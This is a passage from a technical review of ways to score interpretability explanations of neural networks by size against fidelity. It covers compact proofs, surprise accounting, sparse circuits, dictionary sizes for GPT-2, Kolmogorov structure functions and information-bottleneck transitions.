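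They also propose replacing the importance values, which mostly come out as "needed" or "not needed", with a continuous scale, because some subcomponents affect the output a great deal and others only slightly. A trained function could predict, for each subcomponent on each input, how accurate a description would have to be before it needed to include that subcomponent. The same decomposition could then provide a short, rough description with only the most important subcomponents, or longer and more accurate ones, up to a full reproduction of the model's behaviour.

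The current importance values already allow this to a limited extent, since an analyst can raise the cut-off from 0 to 0.5, which raises the loss from 2.94 to 3.02. Under the proposal, the subcomponents would stay the same at every setting, and the analyst would choose how many to include.

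## Can an explanation be charged for its own length?

A list of the parameter components used on an input can be short even if explaining how they produce the output takes a long argument. Some researchers therefore score the whole explanation of a behaviour. They measure the length of a proof, the number of coincidences an explanation relies on, or the size of a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, and weigh that against how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for.

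### Proving that a network finds the largest number

Someone who understands why a network succeeds should be able to prove that it succeeds without trying every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measure of understanding, using computer-assisted proofs that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. Running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a lot of computation and no understanding. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. A proof that uses the network's mechanism can require checking fewer cases than the exhaustive one, but it usually guarantees a lower accuracy.

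Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers with different random seeds on their Max-of-K task, in which a network reads K numbers and must output the largest. The main experiments use four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. Each of the 151 networks has one attention head, no MLP layer and, at the dimensions they give, 8,320 weights. On average, these networks get 99.92% of inputs right. Gross and colleagues also checked their method on another 604 networks with various values of K.

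The networks solve the task in two steps. The attention head attends more to larger numbers, so 41 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as 40. It then copies the most-attended number to the output.

Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies, one of which is the exhaustive check. Another, the "cubic" proof, relies on the network having three separate paths: one that determines where to attend, one that copies, and one that bypasses the attention head. Because of how these paths combine, the network must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three different numbers, so the proof checks only those. The other 100 strategies are "sub-cubic", meaning that their work grows more slowly than the cubic proof's as the number of possible tokens increases. They also use the account of what each path does. For example, some replace the table that determines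 attention with an approximation in which only the size of the attended number matters, then assume the worst case for whatever the approximation leaves out.

The table gives averages over the 151 networks for some of these proofs. "Unexplained dimensions" are the values someone would still have to measure, assuming the proof is right about the network's structure, to describe its behaviour completely.

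| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention approximated | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the exhaustive one, and its lower bound on accuracy is less than five percentage points lower. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowers the bound by another 25 points. Most of the reduction in length therefore comes from knowing how the three paths fit together, with relatively little from knowing what each path does. Someone might find a better short proof, since the table covers only strategies the researchers thought of.

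Understanding can also improve a proof without changing its length. The two sub-cubic proofs with bounds of 70.2% and 34.9% take about the same number of operations. The one with the higher bound relies on some quantities in the network barely changing with one of their inputs. It treats their average separately and assumes the worst case only for the small variation around it. Bounds also tended to be higher for networks whose attention was close to the simple approximation, although in the clearest case this closeness explained only about 41% of the variation in bounds between networks.

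According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a good explanation in this framework should allow a tighter bound for a given proof length, or a shorter proof for a given bound. One explanation is therefore better than another if it gives both a tighter bound and a shorter proof. This test can't determine whether the cubic or the sub-cubic proof is the better explanation, because there is no rule for trading operations against percentage points. The method favors the coarsest description whose errors a proof can keep small, and the analyst decides how small they must be.

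A short proof also isn't necessarily a short description of the network. The sub-cubic proof leaves about 2¹³ (8,192) values unexplained, which is roughly the number of weights. It mainly reduces the work of checking 16.8 million inputs.

Each proof consists of a program that computes the bound and a written argument that the program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. Gross and colleagues count only the operations the program performs toward a proof's length, since they expect any reasonable argument to be much shorter than the list of weights. One argument also serves all 151 networks, much as a sender transmits a dictionary only once. But a person who wants to understand the network has to follow the argument, which contains the cleverest ideas. Two proofs with the same number of operations could therefore differ greatly in how hard they are to understand.

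### Later proofs and accumulating errors

A proof must allow for the worst case in everything it leaves unexplained. The matrix that determines attention in the Max-of-K networks is a product of several smaller matrices. Approximating the product directly gives a small error. Gross and colleagues also tried approximating the smaller matrices one by one and assuming that the errors combined in the most harmful way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

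They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why such errors do not accumulate. If so, proof length penalises a high-level explanation for noise that has little to do with the mechanism, and pushes the analyst towards a finer level than the mechanism requires.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem in networks that add two numbers modulo 59. These networks represent numbers as waves, and earlier researchers had found that the MLP layer doubles the waves' frequency. But they showed this by listing the layer's output for every input, so their account was no shorter than an exhaustive check. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron in effect computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. Together, the neurons approximate an integral whose value is a wave of the required frequency.

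Checking this explanation takes time proportional to the number of neurons and doesn't require running through the inputs. For the four main frequencies in one network, the resulting proof guarantees a relative error of at most 48% to 70%, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding, because they could not show with little computation how neighbouring errors cancel.

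The method has been most useful for deciding between explanations. Two earlier papers explained differently how small networks learn the operation of a finite group, such as applying one rearrangement of five objects after another. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third explanation that unifies them. Its program uses an explanation to build an idealised network, then bounds how far the real network can depart from it. For 45% of the networks trained on rearrangements of five objects, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and it ran three times faster than an exhaustive check. Wu and colleagues could get no useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. A weaker guarantee could mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the bound is too loose.

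People wrote all these proofs by hand for very small networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, a proof could be built automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several layers from a single list of features. If ε is the largest possible error after one layer, the error after the next is at most

K × ε + (the error that the next layer adds)

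where K is the largest factor by which that layer can stretch a difference between two activations. If K were 2 in each of 12 layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 41. With current crosscoders, the bounds for a whole model are useless, though the bound for a single MLP layer is not.

Part of the error that each layer adds comes from features that meet at the same neuron, where their effects don't simply add up. The researchers turned this part into a training penalty and tried it on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. The strongest feature's share of the input to an average neuron rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the middle layer preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty.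 Proof length thus gives a reason to prefer features that interact little, which neither L0 nor the description length of activations provides, although the analyst still chooses the strength of the penalty.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on Max-of-K, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in 2024 alongside that work, proposes replacing proofs with heuristic explanations. These assume that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. Mathematicians reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. Such conclusions can be revised if someone finds more structure. For Max-of-K, ARC produced a heuristic explanation that roughly follows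 the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of assuming the worst case. Its estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did.

ARC scores a heuristic explanation by

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

The first term counts the things in the explanation that just happened to work out, or equivalently its free parameters. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is given the explanation. Together they form another two-part code. Because both terms are in bits, they can be added to identify a single best explanation, which isn't possible with proof length and accuracy.

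ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It has a top half and a bottom half, each with seven AND or OR gates and some NOT gates. A final gate combines the two halves. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs.

| What the explanation has pointed out | Surprise of the explanation | Remaining surprise | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
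| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise, like a coin toss. Noticing the final OR gate lowers this to log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, because an OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time. Next, comparing 15 pairs of corresponding connections in the two halves reveals a regular pattern of NOT gates. The halves therefore tend to disagree, which raises the probability of TRUE to about 78%. Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. The bottom half therefore always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of the two is always TRUE.

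The NOT gates reduce the total by only 0.08 bits, although the full explanation depends on them. An analyst who added one pattern at a time until the gains became small would have stopped at 107 bits.

As with any two-part code, the best explanation depends on the amount of data. If someone had tried only 50 inputs, explaining the final OR alone would give a total of 21.75 bits, compared with 23 for the full explanation. The logic circuit has exactly 256 possible inputs, so that is the natural number to use, but for a language model the analyst has to choose a set of texts. Surprise accounting therefore favours the level at which further detail would add at least as many bits to the explanation as it saves on the chosen inputs. ARC accepts that the best explanation can even be a lookup table, for instance when a network has memorised facts and no other explanation has a lower total.

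Here too, the 23 bits leave out part of the explanation: the layout of the circuit, the idea of comparing its two halves, and the rule of logic that makes one half the opposite of the other. The final OR takes a single bit only if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand.

ARC suggests deciding when to stop looking for a better explanation by comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. The builder of the example chose the top half at random and then copied and negated it, so there should be no further structure to find. The comparison would tie the choice of level to the network's history instead of to a tolerance the analyst sets. For a trained network, it requires measuring how much training selected for the behaviour, so ARC expects to have to develop the explanation in parallel with training.

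For neural networks, the 2024 post proposes that ARC start from a general explanation with many free parameters, perhaps similar to an autoencoder, and adjust those parameters by gradient descent to minimise the total surprise. ARC would then use the result to verify properties of the network or detect unusual behaviour. The post gives bit counts only for the logic circuit, so it provides no evidence about which level surprise accounting would favour in a trained network.

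### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

Counting the connections in a circuit is much easier than measuring surprise. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models to have small circuits. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark.

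For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means giving the correct answer a probability of about 86%. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons and similar single channels, and its edges are the non-zero weights between them. The search deletes nodes by freezing them at their average activation. Circuits in weight-sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well, and this held across the range of target losses they tried. They chose 0.15 as a tolerance, since adding edges could lower the loss to reach any accuracy they wanted.

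The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another distinguishes double from single quotation marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 connections in total, including the nine in the circuit.

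Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the model closes two lists if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a low loss on the original task, because nobody had selected the circuit for predicting such failures.

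Setting more weights to zero in a model of a given size makes the circuits smaller but the model worse, while widening a model with the same number of non-zero weights makes the circuits smaller and the model better. However, counting edges leaves out the bits needed to specify which weights are non-zero. If one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, locating each non-zero weight takes about 11.4 bits. A model four times as large with the same number of non-zero weights needs about two more bits for each, which is far too little to cancel a 16-fold difference in edges.

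The number of edges also doesn't measure how much information each node carries. Gao and colleagues tried replacing every node in a circuit with a two-valued switch. The results were noisy, but this tended to work less well in models with fewer non-zero weights at a given total size. An explanation with fewer edges may therefore have to describe activation strengths in more detail, which would offset some of the saving.

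Networks score better on circuit size at a fixed loss when their behaviour depends on few individual weights. This score doesn't determine whether to use weights or larger units as the parts of an explanation, because the researchers fixed the unit when they defined nodes and edges. Training a network so that single weights can serve as its parts takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of similar ability. The method has not yet scaled beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability.

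Gao and colleagues tested whether ordinary models work similarly by training sparse models together with translations between their activations and those of an ordinary model. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translating the change into the ordinary model's activations made the ordinary model much more likely to output the other mark. A second task showed a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary.

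### Can the loss identify the better circuit?

Scoring circuits by size at a fixed loss only makes sense if a lower loss means a better circuit. To test a circuit, researchers have to replace the signals from everything outside it, for example with signals recorded on another prompt, average signals or zeros. The circuit's parts then receive inputs they might never receive in the complete network.

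In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this can lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They used four automatic methods to find circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models, and compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same method. The faithfulness score measured how close each circuit's output probabilities were to the complete model's on 100 prompts. To test behaviour separately, they measured how often each circuit gave the right answer on 100 new prompts. For three of the tasks, an answer counted as right if it matched the complete model's, even when the model was wrong.

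The table shows how often the circuit ranked higher by the faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts. The figures in brackets show how many percentage points worse it did, on average, in those cases.

| Method of finding circuits | Signals from another prompt | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
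| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

When the replacement signals came from another prompt, as is usual, the score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. These mistakes made little difference, however. Each test used 100 prompts with three sets of replacement signals, so for a task with one answer per prompt, a difference of one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Some of the mistakes may have occurred because the two circuits were nearly equal.

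The behavioural test also alters the network, because Geng and colleagues had to replace the signals outside the circuit to run it. They always replaced them with signals from other prompts, which may partly explain why scores based on averages or zeros agree with the test less often. But the larger losses are hard to dismiss. When they made circuits by editing known ones for a task about comparing years, and used zeros for the score, the worse circuit scored better in 53% of pairs, with an average loss of more than 25 percentage points.

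To find the cause, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly on two separate sets of prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 changes, each restoring some of the complete model's original signals outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one change made the score rank the better circuit higher on both sets. This shows that a suitable change usually exists, but not that most changes would work. Because the circuits themselves stayed the same, the replaced signals must have contributed to the wrong rankings.

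This matters for any measure of circuit size at a fixed loss, because a replacement that changes the loss can also change which circuit is the smallest within the tolerance. Gao and colleagues used average signals as replacements, and they acknowledge that their circuits would not fully pass a stricter test in which supposedly irrelevant nodes can each take any of their normal values. They did check that removing the circuit's nodes from the complete model severely damaged performance. Geng and colleagues did not test weight-sparse models, so their error rates may not carry over to them.

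Formal verification could reduce the dependence on particular replacements. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that find circuits guaranteed to agree with the model over a continuous range of inputs or replacement signals, and to be minimal in one of several senses. The analyst still has to choose the range.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply verification to sparse autoencoders and transcoders. They take a region of activations around a given sentence, meant to cover versions with synonyms, and look for the smallest δ such that no number in the reconstruction is off by more than δ anywhere in that region. A search for bad cases gives a lower bound on δ, and a verifier proves an upper bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rise in later layers. Because the lower bound rises too, they indicate that later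 reconstructions are less accurate, and that the high upper bound is not only due to a loose proof.

When Ladner and Althoff retrained the SAE for one layer of GPT-2 to be easier to verify, the proven limit on its worst-case error fell by about 90%, and it used 81% fewer features per input. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were proven to stay among the strongest when synonyms replaced the original words. The SAE may not be the cause, since GPT-2 itself changes its next-token prediction for 21% of sentences when a single word is replaced by a synonym.

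They also point out that an SAE with the same features active on every input would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the model. Their limit on the error guards against this, but it does not penalize length because it applies equally to an SAE with ten active features and one with a thousand. It also covers only one layer at a time, because verifiers cannot yet follow a whole set of inputs through a complete language model.

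## What would make one trade-off between size and fidelity special?

Every method described so far requires the analyst to set a number, such as an error tolerance for dictionaries, penalty weights for parameter components or a target loss for circuits. The choice would matter much less if one setting stood out, so that analysts with very different standards of accuracy all arrived at the same description. Whether one can stand out this way depends on the shape of the curve relating the length of the best description to its error.

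### Why ordinary MDL stops by itself

Statisticians who use MDL don't need a tolerance, because their data are finite and noisy. A parameter that only fits noise shortens the encoded data by about 0.72 bits on average, however many observations there are. Stating the parameter takes about ½ log₂ n bits for n observations, which is 5 bits for a thousand and 15 for a billion, so including it makes the total description longer. A parameter that captures a real regularity saves something on every observation, so with enough data it makes the total description shorter, however faint the regularity.

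Interpreters have almost no noise to limit how detailed their explanations get, which is why Gauderis and colleagues gave up the two-part sum. Interpreters can also run the network on as much text as they like. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their description length because the sender transmits it only once, and the same reasoning removes the limit on how large a dictionary should be.

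Suppose someone adds 25,000 entries to a dictionary for GPT-2 Small. Each entry has 768 numbers, so at 7 bits per number the new entries take about 134 million bits. If they save 10 bits per token, counting both the feature values and the correction of errors, the savings offset those bits after 13.4 million tokens. Leask and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 300 million tokens. Even a saving of a tenth of a bit per token would offset the added bits after 1.34 billion tokens.

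The number of tokens therefore sets how much error to accept, as a tolerance would. The new entries add 134 bits per token if the explanation covers a million tokens, which is more than they save, but only 1.3 bits per token if it covers 100 million, which is much less than they save. The network doesn't determine how many tokens the explanation should cover.

With enough data, the shortest exact description of a network's activations is the network itself plus the text it was run on. GPT-2 Small has about 124 million weights, or 4 billion bits at 32 bits each. After sending the weights, a sender only needs to send the text, at no more than 15.6 bits per token, and the receiver can compute every activation exactly. The 25,000-entry SAE described earlier takes up to 1,405 bits per token and still misses 7% of the variance. By that count, the network plus the text is the shorter message after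 about 3 million tokens. An analyst who minimises the total length on ever more data therefore ends up with the same network they set out to explain.

### When a level stands out

Without noise, something else has to limit the search, and the simplest candidate is a price on error. Let μ be the number of bits that the analyst will pay to remove one unit of squared error. The best description then minimises

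bits + μ × error.

A level stands out if it stays the best over a wide range of prices.

Suppose a source produces numbers of the form ±10 ± 1, with all four combinations of signs equally common. The sender transmits one sign at a time, the larger part first, and the receiver guesses the average of the numbers still possible. A second source, for comparison, produces numbers of the form ±8 ± 4 ± 2 ± 1, which are the 16 odd numbers from −15 to 15.

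| Numbers | Bits sent | Mean squared error | Best when μ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 ± 1 | 0 | 101 | below 0.01 |
| ±10 ± 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| ±10 ± 1 | 2 | 0 | above 1 |
| ±8 ± 4 ± 2 ± 1 | 0 | 85 | below 0.016 |
| ±8 ± 4 ± 2 ± 1 | 1 | 21 | 0.016 to 0.063 |
| ±8 ± 4 ± 2 ± 1 | 2 | 5 | 0.063 to 0.25 |
| ±8 ± 4 ± 2 ± 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 to 1 |
| ±8 ± 4 ± 2 ± 1 | 4 | 0 | above 1 |

For ±10 ± 1, the one-bit description is best over a hundredfold range in the weight given to accuracy relative to size, so two analysts whose weights differ by a factor of 50 could both choose it. For the odd numbers, each intermediate description is best over only a fourfold range, so the same two analysts would choose different ones.

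Sending the sign of a part of size a takes one bit and reduces the error by a², so it is worth sending once μ exceeds 1/a². If the next part has size b, the description that stops between them is the best over a range of μ whose ends differ by a factor of (a/b)². A level stands out when the last part it includes is much larger than the next part it leaves out. There can be several such levels. Numbers of the form ±100 ± 10 ± 1, for example, have two, at one bit and at two bits, each best over a hundredfold range of μ.

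*The information bottleneck and geometric clustering* (Strouse and Schwab, 2017) uses this idea to choose the number of clusters in a set of points. The method weighs the entropy of the cluster labels against the information they give about the points' locations. If one clustering is best for many weightings, the curve has a kink there, and the method chooses the clustering at the largest kink. On data with three equally spaced clusters, this rule picked three over a wide range of settings. Solutions with four clusters recovered little extra information and differed in how they divided one of the true clusters.

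In another dataset, two of the three clusters lay close together. The method requires the analyst to blur each point by some width, and the number of clusters it favoured depended on that width. It favoured three clusters at a width of 2 and two clusters at a width of 8, while at a width of 4 both options were about equally good. Strouse and Schwab present this as a way to study structure at a scale of the analyst's choosing. Both answers reflect something real in the data, but the rule can select one only after the analyst has chosen a scale.

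### Bends that come from the axes

A bend in a plot of error against bits is not enough to make one trade-off special, because its position and prominence can depend on how the plot is drawn. For the odd numbers, the error falls from 85 to 21 to 5 and then flattens, and many people would see an "elbow" at one or two bits. If they left out the first point and stretched the vertical axis to fit, the elbow would move one bit to the right. On a logarithmic axis, it nearly disappears. For a number equally likely to lie anywhere between −16 and 16, each further bit divides the error by exactly four, so the logarithmic plot is a straight line. For ±10 ± 1, the first bit divides the error by 101, and the drop is easy to see on either kind of axis.

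The size of a kink can also depend on units. Strouse and Schwab measure theirs as an angle, which works because both axes are in bits. For ±10 ± 1, with bits on one axis and squared error on the other, the angle at one bit is about 44 degrees. If the numbers are lengths in centimetres, converting them to millimetres shrinks the angle to less than one degree. The range of exchange rates between bits and error still spans a factor of 100, so it is the safer measure.

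The range over which a description is best still depends on how the analyst defines error. With absolute instead of squared error, the one-bit description of ±10 ± 1 is best over a ninefold range, and no intermediate description of the odd numbers is best over more than a twofold range. The first range is still much wider, but no particular ratio marks the point at which a level becomes special.

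### The price of error for eight GPT-2 dictionaries

We can use the upper bounds on bits per token and the errors given earlier to apply the same test to the eight dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained for one layer of GPT-2 Small.

| Entries | Best when μ is (bits per unit of squared error) |
|---|---|
| 768 | below 222 |
| 1,536 | 222 to 260 |
| 24,576 | 260 to 267 |
| 49,152 | 267 to 1,100 |
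| 98,304 | above 1,100 |

The three sizes between 1,536 and 24,576 are never the best but come very close. At a weight of 260 bits, the totals for all six dictionaries from 1,536 to 49,152 entries differ by at most 12 bits, or less than 1%. This stretch of the curve is almost straight. Raising the weight by a fifth, from 222 to 267 bits, moves the best choice from 768 entries to 49,152.

The dictionary with 49,152 entries is best over a roughly fourfold range, no wider than the range for the odd numbers. The fourfold range ends where it does partly because the largest dictionary happens to use slightly more entries per token. The narrow range for the dictionary with 24,576 entries could result from rounding in the published errors.

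This is still only weak evidence against a preferred size, because each size has only one L0 and the bit counts are upper bounds. The minimum for handwritten digits and the stable number of VPD components don't settle whether a preferred size exists, because neither experiment varied the weight given to error.

### Kolmogorov's boundary between structure and noise

In Shannon's theory, the curve can have only certain shapes. A sender with two schemes can use one for some messages and the other for the rest. For ±10 ± 1, sending the larger sign for half of the numbers and nothing for the others takes 0.5 bits on average and leaves an error of 51. The best possible curve can therefore never rise above a straight line between two of its points, which makes it convex. Each further bit removes at most as much error as the one before, so a level can show up as a corner but not as a sudden drop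 after a flat stretch. The slope at each point gives the price at which that point is the best. Still and Bialek describe the same relation for a similar curve in *How many clusters?*

Shannon's curve describes an average over messages from a random source, whereas a trained network is a single object. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to choose models for single objects. It starts from the Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on some fixed computer. A model of x is a finite set S of strings that includes x. The sender describes the set and then says which member is x, which takes log₂|S| bits. Kolmogorov's structure function gives the smallest second part possible for each limit α on the first:

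h(α) = the smallest log₂|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

Suppose a 1,000-bit string x consists of 500 coin tosses followed by 500 zeros. The set of all 1,000-bit strings takes very few bits to describe, but picking x out of it takes another 1,000. The set of strings that end in 500 zeros takes only a few more bits to describe, and picking x out of it takes 500. The sender can shrink this set further by fixing the first toss, then the second and so on, but each step adds one bit to the description of the set and saves one bit in picking out x. The total stays near 500 until the set contains only x.

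In *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, Vereshchagin and Vitányi (2004) use the standard name "minimal sufficient statistic" for the simplest set at which the total reaches K(x). In this example, it is the set of strings that end in 500 zeros. They regard this set as capturing all the meaningful information in x and the remaining 500 bits as noise. A simpler model misses some of the structure, and a more complex one begins to describe noise.

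The total alone doesn't locate this boundary, because the set that contains only x always reaches the shortest total too. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) makes this point to correct textbooks, which often describe the shortest total as a compromise between simplicity and fit. We must therefore look for a simple first part whose total is close to the shortest.

This level is privileged in the full sense, because nobody has to choose a tolerance, but it isn't useful for explaining a network. As above, the shortest exact message for a long record of activations consists of the weights and the text. The sender could count the weights as part of the model, which would then be the set of all records that this network can produce. Or the model could be the set of all records that any network of the same architecture can produce, and the sender would give the weights when specifying the right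 record. The total length is about the same either way, so Kolmogorov's rule selects the second model, which is simpler. The "structure" would then be the architecture, and everything the network learned would count as noise.

This applies beyond neural networks. In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi show that for the overwhelming majority of strings with complexity k, a minimal sufficient statistic contains little more than the number k. Strings that need a complex one exist but are rare. For those strings, Vereshchagin and Shen (2015) explain in *Algorithmic statistics revisited* that some sets always achieve the best possible trade-off, but these sets contain information about how many short programs eventually stop running, which has nothing to do with the particular string. They call the result "a bit confusing" and suggest stricter definitions of a good model. They also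 report a proof that no algorithm given the string and its complexity can find even roughly where the curve reaches its minimum.

A useful boundary therefore requires limits on what counts as a model, and the analyst chooses those limits.

### Curves of every shape

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that Kolmogorov's function can take essentially any shape, within obvious limits, depending on the string. For any whole-number function of α that never increases, starts no higher than the length of the string and ends at the string's complexity, some string has a total description length that follows the function closely. The error is small if the function is simple. As the allowed model complexity grows, the fit of the best model can improve steadily, in several steps, or from poor to perfect with one tiny increase.

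The same is true when the receiver accepts errors. Vereshchagin and Vitányi construct an example in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*. For a string of a million bits, an exact description works out to about 732,000 bits, but about 82,000 are enough if the receiver accepts one wrong bit in six. Accepting more errors barely shortens the description until one bit in three is wrong. A curve for an average source could not stay flat like this and then fall again.

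Vereshchagin and Shen give a more familiar example, a message in an error-correcting code. If the code can repair up to 100 wrong bits, the message can be recovered exactly from any approximation within that limit. A description of such an approximation therefore can't be much shorter than an exact description of the message, and the curve stays flat until the errors exceed what the code can repair.

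So no theorem rules out or guarantees a privileged level, and the shape of the curve has to be measured for each network. Averaging may hide that shape, because Vereshchagin and Vitányi also show in their second paper that the curves of individual strings come close to Shannon's when averaged over a source. If a network's activations had sharp levels at different errors on different inputs, a curve averaged over many tokens could still look smooth.

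In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi measured the curve of error against size for a few small pictures. They replaced Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute, with the size of a compressed file, and used a genetic algorithm to search for the most accurate approximation at each size. One picture, a black-and-white cross of 64 by 64 pixels with 377 pixels flipped at random, compressed to 3,179 bits. As the approximation grew, the error fell steeply and then levelled off sharply at 260 bits. The 260-bit approximation differed from the noiseless cross in only three pixels.

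The total length was also lowest there. Specifying which 377 of 4,096 pixels to flip takes about 1,810 bits, so the cross and the corrections together take roughly 2,070 bits.

A greyscale picture of a mouse, with no added noise, gave a different result. It compressed to 7,995 bits, and no simpler approximation was sufficient, so by this criterion the right level was the whole picture. Yet the quality began to suffer noticeably only after more than half of the information had been discarded. A viewer might well accept a much shorter description, but total length provides no reason to choose one.

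The cross has a clear level because the researchers added noise to a very simple picture. A network's activations are probably more like the clean mouse, with detail at many scales and little that an analyst could call noise. The search would also be hard to apply to a network, because it could take weeks on a desktop computer for a picture that compressed to 20,000 bits, and a single dictionary for GPT-2 contains thousands of times as much information.

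### Transitions and corners

Some trade-offs change in jumps. Around 1990 Kenneth Rose and colleagues studied a clustering method called deterministic annealing, which assigns points to clusters loosely at first and more strictly as a "temperature" falls. The temperature works like the inverse of μ. All points share one cluster until the temperature falls to a critical value, where the cluster splits. With squared error, the critical value is twice the largest variance within the cluster. For ±10 ± 1, the variance of all the numbers is 101, so the first split comes at 202. The resulting clusters each have a variance of 1 and split at about 2. Two clusters therefore persist over a hundredfold range of temperatures, which matches the range of μ found above.

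The information bottleneck extends this idea from squared error to any target that the description should help predict. The analyst looks for a representation Z of an input X that minimises

I(X;Z) − β × I(Y;Z)

where Y is the target, I(X;Z) is the number of bits that Z gives about X, and β sets how much information about Y is worth. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, studied what happens as β rises. They prove that a transition occurs whenever 1/β falls to the square of the strongest correlation between X and Y that Z doesn't yet capture. Each transition adds a new component of the relation between them, starting with the strongest.

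The separation of scales matters here too. Suppose X and Y are Gaussian and related through two independent components. If the correlations are 0.9 and 0.3, the transitions come at β = 1.23 and β = 11.1, and the representation contains only the stronger component over the ninefold range between them. If the correlations are 0.9 and 0.8, the second transition comes at β = 1.56, so this range is much narrower.

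Wu and Fischer tested the theory on image classifiers. For four classes of handwritten digits, their algorithm predicted three transitions, and the classifiers learned the classes in order of how noisy their labels were. For CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it predicted nine transitions, one fewer than the number of classes. Many of these matched visible jumps in accuracy, though the algorithm seemed to miss some later jumps. But the information in the representation also rose continuously between the predicted transitions at β = 1.21 and β = 1.61, so β still affected the description there.

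These jumps also depended on noise, as the bend for the cross did. The researchers had made some of the labels wrong, including 20% of those for CIFAR10. Without such noise, each input determines its label, and Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that the curve then rises in a straight line until Z contains all the information in Y, and is flat after that. The description at the corner where the two lines meet is the best for every β above 1, so it stands out as much as any level could when levels are judged by how wide a range of β they are best for.

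That description is a copy of the answer. In the blue-square example, half of the pictures are blue and half are squares, so the network outputs "yes" for a quarter of them. The answer carries 0.81 bits, which is where the corner is. The representation there is only "yes" or "no" and contains nothing about colour or shape. Kolchinsky and colleagues add that every point on the rising line has an equally trivial solution, which gives the answer some of the time and nothing otherwise.

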